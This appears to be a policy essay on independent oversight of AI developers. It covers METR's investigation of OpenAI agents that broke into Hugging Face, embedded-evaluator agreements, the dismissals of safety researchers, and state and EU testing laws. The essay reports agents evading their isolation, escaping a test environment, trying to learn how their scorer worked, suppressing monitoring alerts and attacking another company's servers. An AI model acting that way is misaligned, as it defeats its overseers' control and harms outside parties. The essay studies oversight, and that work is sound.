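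METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to its offices. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. After the investigators drafted a report, OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had assembled the data and to run more experiments. In their second draft, the investigators pointed out that the records were incomplete, so they returned on 15 and 16 August and received a much fuller set of transcripts.

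The extra visits improved the findings. For example, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", a word the agents often used, meant a stage of a project. On the last visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. If the investigation had ended on 31 July, they might have published the mistake.

By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private written reasoning. The transcripts were extremely long, and three people reading for all six days would have had about seven minutes for each. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

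The evaluators still learned things that outsiders could not have discovered. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The Decoder had reported that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test, but better protection for the solutions would not have removed the main motive METR found.

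OpenAI limited the investigation to dates it chose. The scope left out earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's handling of what happened and planned remedies. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general terms of the investigators' work. The private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

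OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims, but a reader could easily assume they had endorsed it.

METR wrote with unusual frankness that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. These concerns affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. METR stands by its conclusions. Although it took no fee, it depends on companies' invitations, so it had a reason to be gentle, much like a paid auditor who hopes to keep a client.

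A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. The board has a legal right to the wreckage and the records, so it doesn't need to stay on good terms with an airline to investigate that airline's next crash.

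### From pledges to bargaining

On 12 September, Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies as part of his plan to slow the technology's progress. He wanted them to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, and the company later said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, set out what independence requires in a public letter of 18 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three of the letter's minimum conditions. AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and its pay should not depend on its findings. The forum also calls for evaluators to have broad access, control over their findings and protection from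 retaliation. More than 200 researchers eventually signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House document, which does not specify how independent evaluation should work.

In private, the companies asked for more control than their public promises implied. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, cites two people who knew about the talks. They said that as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

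Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over whole reports and normally redacted only confidential information.

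Companies have some reason to fear leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a thief who broke into an evaluator holding details of several companies' unreleased models could do far more damage. Still, a company can protect a secret by controlling where people read it, as OpenAI did when it made visitors use OpenAI devices on its premises. It needs control over the published text only if it does not trust the evaluator to leave secrets out.

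One of the people who spoke to Reuters said Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. On 14 October, METR proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about what a company had withheld. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### What the agreements allow

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is creating three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. Only METR has reached the top level, where six of its employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

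OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in mid-November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will examine misbehaviour in one very large training run. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

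The two tables compare the terms, drawing on announcements by Transluce and the developers, press reports, and the long extracts in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dash marks a term missing from these sources.

| Evaluator | Duration | Systems seen | Staff interviews | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | — | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk staff see them | Yes, and Anthropic encourages staff to share information | None |
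| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | One chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | — | — |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Investment planned over five years | Training and decisions, with details unsettled in October | Yes, as announced | Anthropic pays |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Yes | — |
| METR at OpenAI | — | Saved versions and records from one training run | — | None |
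| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A few models, selected tests and transcripts | Yes, with some researchers | None |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | The internal workings of models | Works with OpenAI's researchers | — |

| Evaluator | What the developer can redact | Right to publish | Right to report what was withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, with no veto | Yes, and METR can dispute it publicly |
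| SecureBio at Anthropic | — | Only with Anthropic's approval | — |
| Accenture at Anthropic | — | More limited than METR's | — |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Yes |
| METR at OpenAI | Confidential information, under OpenAI's usual practice | — | Major redactions, under the same practice |
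| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, except for results on internal-only models | Yes |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | — | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | — |

As written, METR's agreement with Anthropic is the strongest of the seven, but accounts of its limits differ. CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's design) are off limits, whereas UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes them as information that Anthropic can redact. The difference matters because an evaluator who has seen the architecture can say whether it makes a model harder to monitor, even if the details stay secret, instead of only repeating what the company says.

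Accenture's access seems to have shrunk, or at least started small. In September, Anthropic said its embedded evaluators would have access "comparable to an employee's", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In October, Anthropic said all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with less access and weaker rights to publish.

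OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi adds that the evaluators cannot use Slack, the messaging service where much of a technology company's daily discussion happens, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's task was smaller than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A wider study of its monitoring systems still depended on agreement about the scope.

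OpenAI presents these agreements as a first phase and says it designed them with the evaluators to balance access against security. That is a fair reason to start with short projects, since neither side has done this before. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December, and both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027. The scope of the second round will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than the terms of the first.

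Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish the results for such models. If it found that OpenAI's tests reliably caught deception in released models but missed it in the internal one, the public would learn only about the released models. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This gives directors information that executives have not filtered, though it helps the public only if the directors act on it.

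Apollo's agreement has a different gap. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings. But an engineer might be the only source for why a team dropped a test. If OpenAI declined to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could tell readers that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not what it was.

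The right to disclose redactions improves on earlier practice. From 21 July to 11 August, a researcher from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's software for monitoring agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two nonprofits could not independently disclose any redactions, so readers had no way to allow for them.

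### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators learn where to look partly from employees. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for reasons that are in dispute.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

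Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, says in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies doing. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that all three said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with executives and board members. They also said that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

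OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers described in their letter. They said the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. The company also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, including that it keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. The three had feared that OpenAI might abandon outside assessment altogether, but the November agreements show that it did not.

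Outsiders can't tell which account is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but their opinion is weak evidence because the investigation was confidential. Safety researchers can leak secrets, and a company is entitled to dismiss employees who do.

The dismissals could damage evaluation even if OpenAI was right to make them. Employees who do not know what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, so they may say less. A developer could reduce this effect by giving its staff a written list of subjects they may not discuss with an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish them for discussing anything else. It could also let the evaluator interview employees without identifying them to their managers.

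### What METR learned at Anthropic, and what readers could not check

METR had deep access to Anthropic for its study of the company, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. The project began before the October agreement, which lets Anthropic redact only a few narrow categories of information.

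METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI development. It concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

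METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7 times in its safety report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The visit raised the published figure slightly, but mainly helped explain the acceleration.

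Access also let METR judge which evidence to distrust. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees had given them little thought, and because making one person faster does not speed up the whole company equally. It also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

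According to METR, Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR acknowledged that the public would therefore have to trust its judgment more than was ideal. METR saw no sign of obstacles that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and was not confident in this conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, as thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes, so readers cannot examine the reasoning on the question that METR found hardest.

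Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" to go faster. This is a serious argument, because a report on a danger can make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, as he acknowledged, and outsiders cannot tell how much was redacted for each reason.

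McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, so he interprets the company's threshold for automated AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who did not present herself as part of the team that studied Anthropic, wrote that on her reading the company had already crossed it. Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stood. If the two disagree, readers will have to decide whether to trust the company's employee or an evaluator who cannot show the evidence.

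Even if nothing more is published, a second evaluator could help by reading the unredacted report and the underlying data, then stating whether the conclusions follow. Its agreement would be more credible if the developer had not chosen the evaluator.

### Whom the evaluators depend on

Accenture has the most obvious conflict of interest, because Anthropic both pays for its evaluation work and is its business partner. In December 2025, the two companies created a joint business group to sell AI services and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Accenture, Anthropic to Jointly Develop Public Sector AI Offerings*. If an Accenture evaluator reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture's own consultants could lose sales. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the evaluators'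 letter rules out this kind of relationship.

Anthropic says it pays Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from a common pool or from governments. Marc Warner, who heads Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. Both statements are reasonable, but neither addresses the companies' joint business. A common pool, like the one in the Gujarat experiment, would remove the fee, but the consultants' sales would still be at risk.

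Goodfire is also in an awkward position because it is assessing a company that might buy it, which is unusual for an independent evaluator. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI. thezvi thinks the arrangement resembles contract work.

METR takes no fee from developers and raises its money from donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August. It does accept free use of AI models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 of free credits in the Hugging Face investigation, less than 1% of what donors committed. Most of the experiments would have been impossible without access to the company's models, so the credits were partly a means of doing the investigation. However, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI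 Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also uses what companies provide for its own research and engineering, which it would otherwise have to pay for. METR could remove the resulting doubt about its independence by buying the credits it needs for that other work.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That doesn't address money from the companies' investors, or friendships. Few people understand AI models well enough to evaluate them, and many of these people have worked together or may want to. An evaluator can sincerely accept a former colleague's explanation when a stranger would have asked for proof.

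METR's November study is some evidence against the charge of favouritism. It reported that Anthropic was accelerating, less than two months after the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. But the finding may not have hurt Anthropic, since investors might welcome news that a company is improving its products twice as fast, and McCandlish said that many of the conclusions matched his own. A finding that stopped the company from launching a product would be a better test.

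Losing access would hurt METR far more than losing free credits. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A developer can put this pressure on an evaluator without making threats, as long as it is free to choose another one next year.

### Inspectors who do not need an invitation

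When Anthropic announced METR's access, it compared the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally placed at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant.

These inspectors have much the same access that AI developers have promised, but federal law guarantees it. A plant must give a resident inspector an office and immediate access equivalent to that of its regular employees. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The operator may not punish employees for taking a safety concern to the NRC. If a similar rule had covered Korbak and his colleagues, OpenAI might still have dismissed them, but it would have had to justify doing so to someone with the power to see the evidence.

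| | Resident nuclear inspectors | Examiners inside large banks | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Law | Law | A contract with the developer |
| Who pays them | The regulator | The regulator | Donors, the evaluator or the developer |
| Who can remove them | The regulator | The regulator | The developer, by not renewing |
| What follows a bad finding | Orders, fines or closure | Orders, fines or private demands | Publicity, or a complaint to the board |
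| What the public sees | Most inspection reports | Very little | Reports, after redaction |

The AI evaluators have one advantage over the bank examiners: METR can tell the public what it concluded about Anthropic. Bank examination reports are confidential by law, partly because news of a problem could cause depositors to withdraw their money. But a bank examiner's agency can force a bank to make changes, though the public may never hear about them, and METR has no such power over Anthropic.

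Inspectors who have legal powers and are paid by the public can still miss a danger. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a large hole in the reactor's steel lid over several years, while inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) worked on the site. When workers found the hole in 2002, only a thin inner lining still held back the pressure. The NRC had earlier let the plant delay an inspection shutdown by several weeks, and the agency's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's finances had influenced this decision.

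Public employment does not prevent regulatory capture either. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine its failures. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks.

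The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer it assigned to Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that the bank lacked a proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months, and denied that her conclusion was the reason. She sued, and a judge dismissed the case before trial. But she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in the excerpts journalists published in 2014, her colleagues sounded reluctant to challenge Goldman.

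Segarra's employer was a public body, and the bank she examined could not dismiss her. The pressure she described came from colleagues who dealt with the bank every day and wanted to keep its cooperation. METR described a similar concern for its relationships with companies after only six days at OpenAI. Regulators try to limit such attachments by rotating staff. The NRC, for example, has generally moved resident inspectors to another plant within seven years. An AI evaluator could also have its embedded staff collect evidence while colleagues who never visit the company write the conclusions.

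Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He calls METR's work a pilot and would judge it by whether the team grows as the models become more capable. Dozens of government examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase when its traders hid their losses in 2012, and the bank still kept important information from them. When the examiners discovered this, they could demand records and fine the bank. An embedded evaluator who found that Anthropic or OpenAI had withheld a record could complain to the company's executives or directors, publish a carefully worded objection, or leave.

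## How can a regulator check results it cannot reproduce?

Unlike an evaluator who works inside a company by invitation, a regulator can force the company to hand over a missing record if the law gives it that power. But most of the new AI laws mainly require developers to publish documents about themselves, and few regulators have the staff, computing power or private test questions to repeat a developer's tests. Regulators therefore have to check many results indirectly, by looking at how the developer produced them.

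### What three American states require

Most of the duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, such a developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

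SB 53 does not give that office the right to test a model or see the records behind a summary. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The exemption is sensible because honest researchers are often wrong, but the state would usually need the internal records to show that a statement was not made in good faith.

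An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the private bodies that might do such checks.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of California's law. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules, and may consider extra reporting requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The act does not mention test records, and a developer might go to court over a rule that demanded them. Still, New York could require much more than California without passing another law.

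Illinois went further, becoming the first state to require independent audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The auditor reports on any material departures from the law's requirements and on the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor signs the report.

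The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but not whether its models are safe. A developer with an undemanding framework could therefore pass every year. The chemical industry's certifiers had a similar task, with no clear benefit. An audit would still help to settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, although the auditor's opinion might arrive a year after the release.

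The Illinois auditor will also see more than the state does. The developer may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If it blacked out its reason for abandoning a test, the regulator would not see an explanation that the auditor had seen. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as the need for secrecy allows.

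All three states require developers to report a "critical safety incident", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two. The narrow definition covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion of known damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' behaviour met the criteria for deception, which could be disputed at length. A regulator that relied on these reports might therefore not have been officially told about the year's best-known AI accident.

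SB 53 and the Illinois law also protect safety staff who report a serious danger to certain people, such as the attorney general, a federal authority or their own manager, but not to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Those conversations alone would probably not have been protected, though his internal warnings might have been. In California, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

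### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. The main testing duty is in *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, reproduces online. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods and deliberately attack them to find weaknesses.

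A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model, including at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

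The Commission can also test models itself. Since August 2026, the act has allowed it to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance if documents do not provide enough information (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*). The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can get access to a model to evaluate it. The Commission's decision must specify what access it wants and by when. It can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that it cannot learn which questions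 the evaluators asked and train its next model on them.

METR negotiated similarly broad access at Anthropic, but Anthropic granted it by contract. A developer that refuses the Commission, or gives it misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Under *Article 93* of the act, the Commission can request safety measures or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In an emergency, the new regulation also lets the Commission block a model from the market before completing a case, if there is preliminary evidence of a violation.

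| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, of compliance | Not in the act, though the Code asks for outside evaluators |
| Regulator's right to test a model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

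The state fines are small compared with the money at stake. In the earlier illustration, each week of delay cost the developer $10 million, so launching about 17 hours sooner would cover a $1 million fine. A state therefore has to rely more on the embarrassment of a public case than on the fine.

The EU's powers are also limited, because the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research or development before putting them on the market. It is therefore uncertain whether the Commission could examine such a model while it remained inside the company, even though it can apparently stop a launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on a model OpenAI had not released.

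The Commission may also struggle to find independent experts. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider their contracts with any developer over at least the past 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have all worked with developers in that time. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission will often have to choose between experts who know the companies well and experts who have no ties to them.

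Both sides criticised the draft of these rules. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that limited access makes evaluations less rigorous and reduces people's confidence in the findings. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, told the Commission that the draft needed "significant improvements". The final text clearly favours broad access. But the powers are only four months old, and a company that receives a demand for its weights may well challenge it in court.

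### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit is the first major attempt to enforce the law against a developer for how it tests its models.

OpenAI does not dispute that its agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive. His office says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has tested any of these allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California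 AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

A spokesman for OpenAI said California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

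News reports describe claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, both under laws much older than SB 53. Bonta may have used these laws partly because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, and that he is also seeking $2,500 for each violation. The penalty would be only $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

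The case also shows how hard it is to get records from a reluctant company. Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later that month. According to the complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop and relayed by The Vanguard USA, OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Either way, the state went to court without the answers it wanted about those 80 incidents.

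Bonta instead relied partly on what OpenAI had published. He cited its October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If disclosures like these mainly help the state sue, companies will make fewer of them. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting much lower penalties for failures a company reports promptly than for those it conceals.

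If California wins, someone will have to tell the judge whether OpenAI's new monitoring works. Like any regulator, that person will have to work out what kind of access they need to support a given conclusion.

### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access by what it lets an auditor see and do. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings and retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and tested the model, such as code, training data, documents and internal test results. Interviews with staff can also provide this information.

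An auditor can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous by sending it requests, because one success is enough. The auditor can also measure how often the model refuses a standard set of requests. Getting no dangerous answers is much weaker evidence that the danger is absent. If an auditor sends 1,000 randomly chosen requests and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar requests from users would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers. Attackers may succeed more often, because they don't choose requests at random and they reuse whatever works.

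An auditor with access to a model's internals can use the model's own calculations to find the wording most likely to break its safeguards, instead of guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which shows what it would do for someone who had stolen it. Retraining is also the best way to check a developer's claim that a model lacks an ability, rather than refusing to use it. But researchers only partly understand the internals of large models, so finding no sign of a hidden ability does not prove that there is none.

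An auditor cannot learn from either kind of testing how many times the developer ran a test before reporting a pass, whether it trained the model on the questions, or who objected to the release. The auditor needs access to documents and staff for that. But documents can be wrong or incomplete, and staff may not know what other teams did, so a regulator can use each kind of access to check the others. For example, if an auditor reads in a document that testers gave a model web access and 64 subordinate agents, the computer records and the model's transcripts should both show it.

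The strongest argument against giving regulators deep access is that model weights are valuable and easy to copy. Casper and colleagues answer that companies can protect them with technical, physical and legal measures, as other industries do with their secrets. An auditor can run tests on the weights without being able to download them. Such measures reduce the risk of theft but do not remove it, because each additional person with access is another possible target.

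*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors state how much confidence their access justifies. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels requiring more access and less reliance on the company's word. At the lowest level, the auditor examines a particular system over a limited time and still takes a good deal on trust. At the highest, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for developers of advanced AI, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for those with the most capable models.

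METR's six days at OpenAI would probably rank near the bottom of this scale, since OpenAI chose the dates and supplied the data. METR's conclusions may still be right, but they depended on OpenAI having handed over an honest set of transcripts. Readers could see this at a glance if the level were stated, whereas "independent investigation" can describe anything from a two-day visit to a year with full access. The higher levels are still largely out of reach, because nobody has yet shown how to rule out deception by a company that controls its own computers.

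### Looking at secrets without taking them away

A regulator can check secret material without keeping a copy. In secure on-site review, inspectors read documents and run tests on the company's premises, using machines that cannot send the material elsewhere. The Illinois law allows developers to insist on this. Developers can also restrict auditors' notes and stop auditors from removing anything.

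These restrictions make leaks less likely, but they also make it harder to check the auditor. If an auditor could keep no notes and the company later disputed a finding, both sides would have to rely on memory. The auditor could instead leave its notes in sealed storage at the company, which neither side could open alone. A court or regulator could then examine the notes if a dispute arose.

The inspectors also work in the company's building, where it can watch what they do. The EU can prevent this during tests of a model by having logging switched off. But companies also use logs to detect theft, and someone who stole an inspector's password could do great damage while logging was off. An outside custodian could instead keep the logs during the evaluation and release them to the company only if there were signs of a break-in.

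### Records that are hard to change afterwards

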